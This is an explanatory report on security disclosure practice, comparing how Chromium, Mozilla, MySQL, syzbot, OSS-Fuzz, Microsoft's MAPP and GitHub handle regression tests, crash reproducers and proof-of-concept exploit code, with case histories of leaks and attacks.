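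Chromium did not date its revision either, but Chrome's security team held this view well before 2026. In February 2023, Chrome for Developers advised against hiding or obfuscating code or commit messages, because attackers "are smart and will work around this", and said the best defence was to ship quickly. Chrome's team came to this view with human attackers in mind, after the experiences of 2019 and 2021. Mozilla reached much the same conclusion later and attributes it to AI.

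The two projects now have similar rules on timing but different reasons for delaying a test. Mozilla considers how hard the flaw would be to understand or trigger without the test, while Chromium considers how easily someone could use the test. If a flaw is obvious from its patch and three lines of JavaScript will trigger it, the test can go in at once under Mozilla's advice, since an attacker could soon write those lines. A Chromium developer may hold the same test back because anyone could copy it.

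Chromium's exception would have suited the 2021 tests, which were JavaScript files that triggered the flaws. It offers more protection than Mozilla's against people who could run a finished test but wouldn't work one out themselves, though they would still need to turn the triggered flaw into a usable attack. Mozilla's exception is a better guide to what a capable attacker gains. Neither rule forbids a delay, so developers in both projects can take either concern into account.

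Chromium and Mozilla also keep the original bug reports private for much longer than the tests. Both versions of Chromium's rules set a 14-week wait, so a report on a flaw marked as fixed on 12 April would open on 19 July. The revised version lets Chromium open reports of low-severity flaws after about four weeks if no developer is actively investigating them. Mozilla usually waits six months and a couple of releases.

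The long wait is useful because a report may contain more than the test does. A researcher who wants to prove that a flaw is serious may send a complete exploit and an explanation of how it works. The regression test only has to fail when the flaw comes back, so a careful developer can often write it without including the exploit or the explanation.

### Weekly and twice-weekly releases

If speed is to replace secrecy, the gap has to become very short. Both browsers have shortened it several times.

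| When | Browser | Release schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | Chrome | Security fixes every two weeks |
| August 2023 | Chrome | Security fixes every week |
| May 2026 | Firefox | A chance to ship fixes every week, starting with Firefox 151 |
| July 2026 | Chrome | Trial of two security releases a week |
| September 2026 | Firefox | A new main version every two weeks instead of every four |

When Chrome adopted weekly updates, Google estimated in *An update on Chrome security updates* (2023) that fixes would arrive 3.5 days sooner on average. If fixes become ready at random times, the average wait is half the interval between releases, or seven days on a two-week schedule and 3.5 days on a weekly one. Two releases a week would cut it to less than two days.

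But before the change, the whole gap was around 15 days, and waiting for a release made up only about half of it. Chrome's staff spent the rest testing the fix, deciding whether to copy it into the stable version and copying it. More frequent releases don't speed up that work. A fix can also miss a release. In 2021, Chrome 90 came out two days after the fix for the companion flaw became public, but it still contained the flaw.

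Mozilla had a similar problem, with some finished fixes waiting weeks for a release, as Meehan (2026) told developers in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*. Firefox had one small release scheduled in the middle of each four-week cycle but was already shipping more than one, often at short notice. The new schedule added a slot in each of the three weeks after a main version, and the release managers could skip a slot if there was nothing good enough to ship. Firefox 152 then had six small releases. From Firefox 155, on 1 September, main versions moved to a two-week cycle, which Mozilla (2026) says will get fixes and finished features to users sooner and make releases more predictable.

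Chrome had a serious failure that same month. Proofpoint's *Once in a BlueMoon* (2026) describes four espionage groups that attacked their targets through a V8 flaw whose fix had been public since 7 August. The security company saw the first attacks on 28 August, but the fix did not reach the stable version until 3 September. That 27-day gap was not much better than the 2019 median of 33 days. The attackers also used another V8 flaw whose fix was public but not yet released, and a Windows flaw that let them escape the sandbox on older versions of Windows.

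Proofpoint thinks whoever built the attack probably worked from the public patches, not from a test. If so, delaying tests might have made no difference. Proofpoint also found several signs that AI had helped, but nothing conclusive. The case supports Mozilla's view that fast shipping matters most, but a weekly release schedule does not guarantee it, because a fix has to get into the stable version before any release can deliver it.

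Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) had acknowledged in July that fixes added to the main branch typically take weeks to reach most users, unless the team backports them because they are severe. It puts the time for triage, fixing, testing and release at one to two days, presumably for the urgent cases. Chrome must then restart before the update takes effect, and users may put this off for longer than the fix took. Bambenek raised the same objection about Windows in 2008. Google is developing a way to replace parts of Chrome while it runs, and on Macs the browser now restarts by itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open.

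The growing number of fixes would also make it harder to keep tests secret. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. AI systems now propose fixes for most vulnerabilities in Chrome and help write the tests. If developers held back all of those tests, they would have more than a thousand delayed changes to track from two versions alone. Attackers have more fixes to examine too, but they can use AI to sort through them.

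### The dispute over MySQL's tests

A browser project that delays a test for four weeks has some extra bookkeeping to do, but withholding tests permanently causes much bigger problems for other people, as developers who worked with the MySQL database complained in 2012. MySQL is open-source software owned by Oracle. MariaDB is a rival version based on the same code, and some of its developers used to work on MySQL.

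In August 2012, MariaDB's *Disappearing test cases* reported that MySQL 5.5.27 contained the usual number of bug fixes but no new tests for them. MySQL's earlier owners had required a test for every fix. The test runner now also looked in a folder marked "internal", which Oracle left out of the published source code, and one commit message showed new tests going there. Oracle did not answer when a MariaDB developer asked about it.

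MariaDB listed the people who would miss the tests. Some wrote storage engines, which handle how MySQL stores its data. Companies such as Facebook and Twitter maintained their own extensions, and Linux distributions patched MySQL before passing it on to users. All of them needed to know whether their changes had broken something. Even users who changed nothing might want to check that a particular bug was fixed, or that a copy they had built themselves worked.

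MariaDB's list is convincing, even though MariaDB competes with MySQL for users and one reader accused it of attacking Oracle to attract them. Anyone who changes a database needs to check that old bugs have not come back. Without the original tests, they have to write their own for flaws they may know little about. A company shipping a modified copy of the badge program has the same problem.

An unofficial explanation emerged in September. The blog post *Simon Phipps explains the truth behind the missing test cases* (2012) relays an anonymous source's account that Oracle's security team had ordered the change and that some MySQL staff were unhappy about it. The source also said that company policy prevented anyone from explaining this publicly. Oracle never confirmed the account, but Sergei Golubchik, a MariaDB developer, accepted it in a comment below the post.

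Golubchik thought the policy was foolish because attackers could easily write exploits from the source code changes, which Oracle was still publishing. Mozilla adopted the same argument more than a decade later, when AI had enabled many more people to write exploits this way. The argument was weaker in 2012, since a patch that was enough for an experienced database developer might not have been enough for most attackers.

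The stronger objection is that Oracle withheld far too much. Most database bugs have nothing to do with security, but Oracle withheld the tests for those fixes too. MariaDB's team was willing to keep a test secret when it had a reason to. Earlier in 2012 it had dealt with a flaw that sometimes let people log in without the right password. It told Oracle first and then the Linux distributions, and published the details only once updates were available. Other developers got the test later.

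## Crash reproducers and fuzzing seeds: syzbot and OSS-Fuzz

A developer who writes a regression test can leave out the dangerous parts of an exploit. Nobody makes that choice for a fuzzer's reproducer, because software finds the crashing input, trims it, stores it and publishes it under a fixed rule.

Google runs two large fuzzing services with almost opposite rules for disclosing crashes. Syzbot tests the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and limits what each program may do. It posts crashes publicly, with reproducers when it has them. OSS-Fuzz tests open-source programs and libraries, and keeps each report private until the project releases a fix or 90 days pass.

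### How a crash becomes a reproducer

Suppose OSS-Fuzz is testing the badge program, and a file of 500 records makes it crash. The service first checks whether the crash matches a bug it has already found, because a fuzzer may hit the same one thousands of times. It then minimises the file by cutting out pieces, rerunning the program, and leaving out any piece that isn't needed for the crash. This may leave only one record, with a length of 200. The service also tries older versions of the program to find the range of changes in which the bug was introduced, and then files its report.

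Minimising spares both the developer and an attacker from searching through the other 499 records. The crashes are also fairly reliable. In Karimi and Chang's mailing-list exchange *validitiy of reporting bugs* (2021), Oliver Chang of the OSS-Fuzz team wrote that all the service's bugs crash consistently and in ways very likely to affect security.

The kernel's input is mostly a series of system calls, the requests a program makes, for example, to open a file or send a message. Since 2017, syzbot has used a fuzzer called syzkaller to run semi-random series of these calls and watch for failures. Its reproducers are short programs that make the calls that trigger the failure. A developer also needs the right kernel to run them on, so syzbot publishes the disk image and compiled kernel on which it found the crash.

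Many kernel crashes never get a reproducer. According to syzbot's documentation, some depend on two events happening at almost the same moment, and others on conditions that built up in the kernel over many earlier tests. According to slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference, about 40% of bugs had a reproducer on most of syzbot's test systems, compared with about 75% on a newer system that works from saved snapshots.

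Missing reproducers matter because maintainers are short of time. syzkaller's *Reporting kernel bugs* warns that bugs without reproducers are "way less likely to be triaged and fixed". A reproducer helps a maintainer find the cause of a bug and then check the fix. A developer can reply to a report by email with a proposed patch, and syzbot will run the reproducer on the patched kernel, according to the Linux Plumbers Conference slides *syzbot automated kernel testing*. In March 2026, for example, a reply on syzbot's public list, *syzkaller bugs*, reported that the reproducer no longer caused any problem after a patch to the wireless code.

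OSS-Fuzz automatically verifies each fix and closes the report, according to an older copy of its instructions. Passing the check doesn't prove that the bug is gone, since a patch might block one input and miss another, and a crash that depends on timing may not appear during the test. But the check settles most cases without an argument. Project Zero's researchers often had to contact a vendor several times about a single report to agree on whether the flaw was fixed, and Silvanovich gives this as one reason why the team's new deadlines no longer depend on a fix. OSS-Fuzz can still tie publication to the fix because a machine can rerun the input.

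### What a seed reveals

A fuzzer also stores inputs that don't cause crashes. The common kind of fuzzer keeps an altered input if it reaches code that no earlier input reached, then uses it as a seed for further alterations. After a few months, the inputs stored for the badge program might include a record with an accented name, one with an empty name and one with a photograph attached. Each record shows how to reach some part of the program.

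A fuzzing seed can save some work for someone who knows where a flaw is but has no input that reaches it. Errata Security considered reaching the flawed code the hardest part of building an attack from a patch. A seed doesn't show which line is wrong or what value would trigger the fault, so a reader who knows nothing about the flaw learns little from even ten thousand seeds except the file format and which features the project tests.

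How much work a seed saves also depends on the program. Anyone could write a valid badge record in a minute, but it is much harder to work out a long series of system calls that puts part of the kernel into an unusual state. An input that already does so may be very useful even if it crashes nothing.

OSS-Fuzz lets projects freely share its test cases and seed collections, including in their own repositories. Sharing ordinary seeds carries little risk and helps developers of forks test their versions. But a project that puts an old crashing input in the same folder publishes the reproducer, even if OSS-Fuzz still keeps its own report private.

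### Two publication rules

| | syzbot | OSS-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets a new report | Kernel developers, through public mailing lists | The project's chosen contacts |
| When the public can read it | When syzbot posts it, fixed or not | When the fix is released, or after 90 days if that comes first |
| When the reproducer becomes public | As soon as syzbot finds one and adds it | When the report opens |

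OSS-Fuzz's *Bug disclosure guidelines* allow one short extension. If the developers say before the deadline that they will release a patch within 14 days after it, the report stays private until the patch is available. A report made on 1 September 2026 would become public by 30 November, or by 14 December with the extension. If the project released its fix on 20 September, the report would become public then. Deadlines that fall on a weekend or holiday move to the next working day.

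The deadline applies whether or not anyone is working on the bug. OSS-Fuzz (2022) warned one project that a report would become public automatically if 90 days passed without a patch. Until then, the service keeps reports private. It has declined to use GitHub's public issue tracker because, it says, the tracker lacks the access control it needs.

OSS-Fuzz used to make a report public 30 days after verifying the fix or 90 days after the report was filed, whichever came first. It dropped the 30-day wait because a patch can reveal the flaw, and Project Zero later did much the same with its own wait. The change had a drawback for users, though. While OSS-Fuzz still used its previous issue tracker, it made reports public about a day after verifying a patch in the project's code, which could be well before the project's next release.

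syzbot doesn't post everything it finds. According to *Making syzbot reports more developer friendly*, a Linux Plumbers Conference talk, some bugs fail an internal check, and syzbot skips others automatically, such as a stall that happened once and has no reproducer. This keeps weak reports out of maintainers' inboxes. It isn't a way of hiding dangerous ones, and syzbot would have trouble recognising those anyway.

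### Serious bugs with mild labels

syzbot gives each report a title based on the first error it detects, such as a write to memory that the kernel had already released. Then it stops the test, because what a damaged kernel does next is of little use for finding new bugs. The title can therefore make a bug look much less serious than it is.

In *SyzScope*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2021), at the University of California, Riverside, measured how often this happens. They classed a bug as high-risk if it let an attacker write to memory improperly, redirect the kernel to code of their choosing, or make it release the wrong piece of memory. They classed everything else as low-risk, including improper reads and the kernel's own warnings. Starting from 3,267 low-risk reports, they dropped those that lacked reproducers or concerned other kernel versions and merged fixed reports that shared a patch,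 which left 1,170. Their software, SyzScope, started from each reproducer and searched past the first error for worse effects of the same bug.

| First error in the report | Bugs examined | High-risk after all |
|---|---|---|
| Improper read of memory | 287 | 137 |
| Warnings and other crashes | 883 | 46 |
| Total | 1,170 | 183 |

Almost half of the improper-read bugs turned out to be high-risk, compared with about one in twenty of the other bugs. Of the 183 bugs, 173 allowed an improper write and 42 allowed an attacker to redirect the kernel's execution.

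SyzScope did not try to get past the kernel's defences, so a bug it rated "high-risk" may not let someone take over a real machine. Zou and colleagues don't claim that every bug it flagged is exploitable, but they studied a few of the most serious more closely and wrote three demonstrations that took control of what the kernel ran next. The count may be too low, because the bugs that were still open got a shorter search.

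The paper's results table lists 52 of the high-risk bugs as still open, but its section on disclosure gives the number as 34. The kernel's developers did not know how serious these bugs were, and the reproducers for them were on a public website. Zou and colleagues had no special access, so an attacker could have downloaded the same files and made the same discovery without telling anyone.

Labels seem to affect how fast people act on bugs. In syzbot's records, bugs labelled as writes beyond the end of a piece of memory took an average of 29 days to fix, while the corresponding reads took 89. Patches for the writes took an average of 59 days to reach one version of Ubuntu, a widely used Linux system, while patches for warnings took 83. Other differences between the bugs may explain part of this. But if maintainers use the label to decide what to fix first, then many of the 137 misjudged reads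 were given too low a priority.

### When the fix comes late

The best-known bug of this kind, later catalogued as CVE-2019-2215, affected Android phones. syzbot reported it, and the kernel's developers fixed it in 52 days. According to Zou and colleagues, the patch then took more than a year to reach the kernels on Android phones, because nobody had realised that the bug could give an attacker full control of most of those phones. Google recognised how serious it was only after someone caught attackers using it.

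The attackers may have learned of the flaw from syzbot, found it themselves or read the patch. OSS-Fuzz's rule would have kept the report private for 52 days and then opened it more than a year before the phones were safe, so this case doesn't clearly support that rule. Both services monitor the original project, but most of the people at risk use somebody else's copy of it.

Some public reports also stay open because nobody has fixed the original program. In June 2019, OSS-Fuzz had 129 open public reports about ImageMagick, a program for converting pictures, and about 38 of them seem to have been security flaws. The deadline had made the crashing inputs public while the bugs remained unfixed. The kernel has had the same problem on a larger scale. In mid-2021, syzbot was reporting more than two new bugs a day, and the average fix took 51 days, not counting bugs that were never fixed. Zou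 and colleagues reported six of their open high-risk bugs to the developers, and two got patches. They heard nothing about the other four, and learned that far too few people were available to deal with syzbot's reports.

Reproducers can help find fixes that are missing from long-term versions of Linux. Many companies build on these versions, which get repairs for years but few new features. When a reproducer crashes a long-term version but not the newest one, either someone fixed the bug and forgot to copy the fix to the long-term version, or the bug never existed in the newest version. *Syzbot 7 years of continuous kernel fuzzing* (2023), from the Linux Plumbers Conference, counted 421 open bugs in one long-term version, 96 of which did not affect the newest kernel. By the following year, syzbot had identified more than 100 fixes that long-term versions probably lacked. Over 70% of these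 fixes needed changes, usually small, to fit the older code.

syzbot publishes the list of missing fixes. Maintainers of long-term versions can work through it, and attackers can read it too. Publishing still seems right, because the fixes are already public and anyone with the reproducers could repeat the comparison, whereas a company that maintains its own kernel may not know that it lacks a fix until someone points it out.

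### Openness and delay

Linux has no central vendor that could take a private report and update everyone. syzbot identifies the file that is probably at fault, looks up the people responsible for it, and writes to them and to a public list. If it picks the wrong person, someone else on the list can step in. Companies that ship modified kernels can run the reproducer on their own versions, as MariaDB's developers wanted to do with MySQL's missing tests. The people running a private system would have to decide which of these companies to admit, and do so for hundreds of findings each quarter, according to the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Syzbot BoF* (2025).

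Supporters of openness can also point out that keeping a fuzzer's bugs secret gives little protection. syzkaller is open-source, so an attacker can run it and find the same crashes, though a published reproducer saves them the computing time and luck this requires. The same argument applies to OSS-Fuzz, whose software is also public, so it can't explain why the two services have different rules. The number of people who need the report better explains the difference. If a library has three maintainers who can release a fix next week, little is lost by telling only them.

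It is hard to say whether openness gets kernel bugs fixed faster, because there is no private version of syzbot for comparison. But public reporting lets outsiders improve the reports, as SyzScope did. Zou and colleagues requested CVE numbers for 32 of the fixed bugs, on the advice of an Ubuntu developer, and had received eight by the time they wrote the paper. When one of those CVEs became public, Ubuntu, Fedora, Red Hat and Debian all acted on it immediately.

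syzbot could instead post each crash straight away and send the reproducer only to maintainers until there is a fix. That would stop people from simply downloading a working input. It would also take the reproducer away from the companies downstream and from researchers like those in Riverside, who couldn't use any report that lacked one.

Some projects want more delay than OSS-Fuzz offers. When Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, joined the service, one of its developers wrote in *doc* (2021), a discussion of the project's fuzzing instructions, that they might keep a report private for more than 90 days in an extremely rare case. None of the bugs found until then would have needed the extra time.

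### Changes in 2025 and 2026

syzbot was still posting new crashes publicly in March 2026. Its developers' plans for the year, as they presented them at the Linux Plumbers Conference in December 2025, included a more basic problem with publication: its emails lacked a proper digital signature, which had drawn complaints.

OSS-Fuzz now attaches patches to eligible reports of memory flaws in C and C++ programs, according to Google's *From finding to fixing*. The patches are written by CodeMender, Google's AI system for fixing vulnerabilities, and projects can opt out. This may help small teams meet the 90-day deadline, but someone still has to check that each patch is right, and running the reproducer is the obvious first test.

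OSS-Fuzz may come under pressure to shorten its disclosure deadline. According to its guidelines, it follows Google's standard disclosure policy, but the shorter deadlines Project Zero has announced apply only to Project Zero's own reports. If OSS-Fuzz adopted them, more reproducers would become public before a fix existed, and volunteers run many of the projects that would be affected. Vendors raised a similar worry with Project Zero, and Silvanovich says this is why it is shortening its deadline in stages.

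AI is adding to the number of known kernel bugs much faster than fuzzers did. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a single run that validated 948 flaws in Linux and generated patches for them, for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. Each flaw could give an ordinary user more control over a machine than they should have. A third were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. The article doesn't say where those discussions took place, but if they included syzbot reports, they would be further examples of public crashes whose importance nobody had recognised.

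Downstream companies are trying to keep up. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reported that Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, moved its stable updates to a two-week cycle in September. The number of kernel CVEs has risen steeply, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026). In 2021, four Linux distributions acted in response to a new CVE number, but a new one is much easier to overlook among thousands of others.

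Some maintainers no longer think private handling is worth the trouble. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote on a security mailing list that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that other overwhelmed maintainers seemed to agree, including those of the Linux kernel.

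The cURL project now wants reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in its public tracker, where developers can treat them as ordinary bugs. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, urges other projects to do something similar because they are "drowning in vulnerability reports". The rule saves work and keeps the worst flaws private, as long as reporters can judge how severe a flaw is. For kernel crashes, at least, the SyzScope results suggest that people should look well past the first error before judging severity.

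## Sharing proof-of-concept code: Microsoft's partner programme and GitHub's 2021 rule

A working proof of concept (PoC) is useful to companies that sell antivirus programs and network filters, as well as to maintainers. These companies can use it to check that their products recognise and block an attack on machines that still lack the patch. Microsoft gives some of them confidential details of vulnerabilities in advance, sometimes with PoC code. Many researchers instead publish their code openly on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site for storing and sharing programs.

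### A head start for security companies

The confidential scheme is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which had 47 partners by July 2009. Before MAPP, the security firm Sourcefire needed about eight hours to reverse-engineer a flaw, write a PoC and build a way to detect attacks, according to Microsoft (2009). MAPP shortened the process. The eight-hour figure comes from a press release and covers only one firm, but it suggests why a head start matters. Errata Security estimated in 2008 that attackers could have an exploit within a day of a major patch. At that pace, a defender who needs eight hours would use up a third of the available time.

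Partners sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not make attack tools. Under Microsoft's current rules, they receive technical details six hours, 24 hours or five days before the monthly patches, depending on their record and on whether any law obliges them to report flaws to somebody else. A small invited group also helps test the guidance. PoC code comes only occasionally. After 30 days, each partner must report which flaws it built protections for. (AI companies now run vetting programmes of their own for security professionals who want to use models for such work.)

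Every new partner can protect more customers but is also another possible source of a leak.

### The Remote Desktop leak of 2012

In May 2011, the Italian researcher Luigi Auriemma found a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for operating a computer from somewhere else. A worm might have used the flaw to spread. Auriemma reported it to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a bug bounty service, which passed it to Microsoft in August. Microsoft released the patch, MS12-020, on 13 March 2012, and warned that it expected someone to write, within 30 days, an exploit that could run code.

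PoC code appeared on a Chinese website two days later. SC Media's *Exploit for gaping Microsoft RDP hole may have gotten help* describes how Auriemma came to recognise it. At first, he thought the Chinese hackers worked in a similar way. But the data the program sent to the target was too similar to the PoC he had given ZDI. The program also contained the label "MSRC11678", where MSRC stands for Microsoft Security Response Center. Auriemma concluded that Microsoft had written the program in November 2011 for internal tests, and that it had probably leaked on its way to MAPP partners. A leak through a Microsoft employee was another possibility.

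ZDI denied responsibility. Writing for Microsoft, Wee (2012) said in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* that the details appeared to match what the company had shared with its partners. In early May, Wee announced in *MAPP Update* (2012) that Microsoft had removed one partner, the Chinese firewall maker Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, from the programme for breaching its non-disclosure agreement. According to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* (2012), Microsoft would not explain how it had traced the leak or what DPTech had done. Outsiders therefore don't know whether someone at DPTech passed the code on deliberately.

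The two-day turnaround proves little, since experienced people could study a Microsoft patch and work out how to cause a crash within hours. The label and the matching data are much better evidence because nobody could have recovered them from the patch.

The leaked code could only crash a computer, and Microsoft knew of no public code that could take one over. The patch protected against both kinds of attack. But Auriemma called the PoC "the starting point for writing a real exploit", and someone was offering $1,500 for the first attack module for Metasploit, a popular security-testing toolkit. Auriemma then published the original PoC because the leaked version was already circulating.

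### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. In July 2025, attackers used flaws in it to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies that ran it on their own servers. One victim was the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers for at least some of the attacks. Beijing denied the accusation.

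Several security experts suspected a MAPP leak because of the dates. Most of these dates come from Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 June | Microsoft first notifies MAPP partners of the flaws |
| 3 July | Second notification |
| 7 July | Third notification, and the first known attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases patches |
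| 19 July | Microsoft publishes a warning about active attacks |

The security company Check Point also saw the first attempts on 7 July, against a major Western government. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors*, these attempts came before anyone had published technical details.

Dustin Childs of ZDI was sure that there had been a leak "here somewhere". According to Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers*, Childs pointed out that the attackers had an exploit before the patch came out, and that it still worked against patched servers. Knowing what Microsoft was about to change would have made such an exploit easier to build. Childs also noted that Microsoft sent MAPP no guidance on two related flaws it catalogued later. This might mean that Microsoft no longer trusted the programme,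 or that its staff were too busy with the fixes.

Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable suggested that the attackers might have worked out the attack themselves. The researcher Soroush Dalili had used Google's Gemini model to help reproduce it, and the attackers could have done something similar. But reproducing a known attack is easier than finding a new one, so Dalili's work doesn't show that the attackers did it without inside information.

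It is also unclear how much notice each partner had, because Microsoft has not said publicly which companies received which notification. A partner that learned of the flaws on 24 June had 13 days to prepare or pass on an attack, but one that heard only on 7 July had a few hours at most. Chinese partners were entitled to at least 24 hours' notice.

It is also unclear which flaws the attackers used at each stage. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) describes attacks on the two flaws that the company had patched on 8 July, while Childs described an exploit that got past those patches. If the first attackers used only the original flaws and the improved exploit came later, its makers could have studied the released patch, and Childs's only evidence would be the date of the first attempts. The German technology site heise says in *Gaps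 in Microsoft SharePoint* that it discussed the evidence for hours without reaching a coherent account.

Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked the details. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that in August, Microsoft spokesperson David Cuddy said there were "multiple working theories on the cause" and did not comment on the findings. Nobody has shown publicly that MAPP was the source, or that the attackers had seen PoC code from it. The article also says Microsoft had suspected at least two Chinese partners of leaking details of flaws in Exchange, its email server software, before a worldwide hacking campaign in 2021.

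### Written descriptions instead of code

Microsoft changed the programme in July 2025 without first publishing a finding. Partners in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government would no longer receive PoC code, only "a more general written description" at the same time as the patches. The current rules give these partners general information six hours before release, but still no PoC code. Microsoft's partner list still includes Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu.

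Under the new rule, a leaker has no finished program to copy and much less time to use the information before customers can patch. The shorter notice may now matter more than the lack of code, since AI agents can find some flaws from a description alone.

Customers of the affected companies lose some protection. A security firm without a PoC has to write its own before it can test a filter properly, and six hours is less time than Sourcefire used to need for the whole job. The firm's customers may therefore have to wait for a filter until after the patch is out, when attackers can study the patch too.

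Microsoft removed DPTech for what it had done, but the 2025 rule applies to companies that nobody has accused of wrongdoing. But a non-disclosure agreement gives little protection if a government can legally demand the same information. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, called the restriction a "fantastic change" because Chinese partners have to respond to their government's incentives. Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich thought public attention to Chinese hacking had probably pressured Microsoft to act, after years of suspicion about leaks.

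### China's ban on publishing exploit programs

Microsoft's concern stems from a Chinese regulation on security vulnerabilities in network products. Two ministries and the country's internet regulator issued it on 12 July 2021, and it took effect on 1 September (Duan and Xie, 2021). Vendors must share vulnerability reports with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*.

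Claims Journal says this duty applies to any company or researcher who finds a flaw. Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, describes a narrower duty for makers of network products to deal with flaws in their own products. On that reading, a Chinese security firm that learned of a SharePoint flaw through MAPP might not have to report it. Cary's argument about incentives would still apply, because a firm may report a flaw to please its government even when the law doesn't require it to.

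Article 9(4) of the same regulation bans publishing programs and tools that exploit vulnerabilities and put networks at risk. An earlier draft, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form*, also banned publishing "methods" designed for this purpose. The Record's summary of the final clause mentions only programs and tools, which leaves more room for a written explanation of a flaw. It is less clear whether the ban covers a PoC that only crashes a program, since officials could decide that this also puts networks at risk.

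A separate clause forbids researchers from disclosing details of a flaw before the vendor has had a reasonable chance to patch it, unless the ministry agrees. The ban on exploit programs, at least as The Record summarises it, has no such time limit, so publishing an exploit would still be illegal after the flaw was patched.

Researchers also must not give vulnerability details to anyone overseas except the product's maker. A researcher in China could therefore report a Windows flaw to Microsoft, but not through a foreign bounty service such as ZDI, which Auriemma used.

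### The Exchange code on GitHub

In March 2021, several groups of hackers were breaking into Exchange servers around the world through flaws that Microsoft had just patched. A researcher posted PoC code for the flaws on GitHub, and GitHub removed it within hours. Motherboard's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub* quotes GitHub as saying the code was for "a recently disclosed vulnerability that is being actively exploited". GitHub acknowledged that such code has educational and research value, but said it had to balance this against keeping others safe.

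Some researchers accused GitHub of protecting its owner, saying it had left up similar code for other companies' products, SecurityWeek reported. CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* describes a wider argument about when researchers should hold back their exploits. Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero said it was unfortunate that researchers could not share tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but he thought the benefits of sharing outweighed the risks.

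Tenable's *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argues that the removal stopped defenders from studying the code to work out how to detect attacks, while attackers kept breaking into servers in large numbers. It is right that the removal didn't hinder groups that already had a working exploit. But other criminals may not have had one, and published code could have helped them join in while thousands of servers were still open to attack. GitHub's explanation was still too broad, because it implied that code should be removed if it targets flaws attackers are using, and those are the flaws defenders most urgently need to study.

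### GitHub's revised rule

On 29 April 2021, GitHub proposed changes to its policy in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021), and it accepted comments until 1 June. It announced the final version on 4 June. *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) says that the earlier wording was broad enough to seem hostile to "dual-use" projects, which can help both defenders and attackers. The revised rule explicitly allows these projects, including exploits.

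The present wording of GitHub's rule treats two kinds of content differently:

- **Content with no dual-use purpose before the abuse.** Users may not use GitHub in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for instance to deliver malicious programs or control hijacked computers. Technical harm means physical damage, downtime, denial of service, data loss or excessive use of resources.
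- **Dual-use content.** GitHub assumes good intentions and leaves it up. It may restrict a particular copy in "rare cases of very widespread abuse", in order to disrupt an ongoing attack that uses GitHub to deliver the exploit or malware.

When GitHub restricts content, people usually have to log in to see it. GitHub disables or removes content only as a last resort. It tries to keep restrictions temporary, contacts the owner where it can, and allows appeals. It does not try to purge every copy of the code. The rule recommends, but doesn't require, that researchers label harmful material clearly and give a contact address for complaints.

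Under this test, attackers must be using GitHub itself to deliver the attack, for example by having a malicious program fetch the exploit from there each time it runs. Active exploitation of the flaw alone, which was GitHub's stated reason in March 2021, is not enough. If an attacker downloads a PoC once, improves it and launches it from another server, the original can stay up. The Exchange code would probably have stayed up too, unless attackers were fetching it from GitHub during their attacks. In that case, GitHub might have had to remove it completely instead of requiring a login, because the researcher had posted it as a gist, a simple format for sharing snippets that GitHub can't always put behind a login.

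GitHub does not make this allowance for npm, its public collection of JavaScript packages, because people use npm mainly to install and run code, not to study it.

The rule doesn't distinguish between patched and unpatched flaws. The news site devtake reported in 2026 that GitHub had banned a researcher over code for a Windows zero-day, citing the 2021 rule. Publishing code for an unpatched flaw is harder to defend than publishing the Exchange code was, because users have no patch to install. The rule handles that difference poorly because it is about how attackers deliver an exploit.

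### Does published code lead to more attacks?

GitHub says in its rule that publishing such code has "a net benefit to the security community". This claim is hard to test, partly because most flaws have no public exploit code and most have no recorded attacks. Householder and colleagues, as summarised by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, found public exploit code for about 4% of catalogued vulnerabilities (3,164 of 75,807). The 2019 paper *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* counted 921 vulnerabilities with recorded attacks between June 2016 and June 2018, or 3.7% of its sample.

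*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes public exploit code and attacks as "only loosely linked", because many flaws with public code are never attacked and many attackers use unpublished code.

EPSS's warning signs include public exploit code and code in commercial and open-source attack toolkits. But public code can help predict attacks without causing them. Researchers tend to write code for serious flaws in popular products, and attackers prefer the same flaws. Sometimes the attacks come first and prompt researchers to publish, as happened with Exchange. Simply counting flaws with both public code and recorded attacks would make Exchange look like evidence that publication is dangerous.

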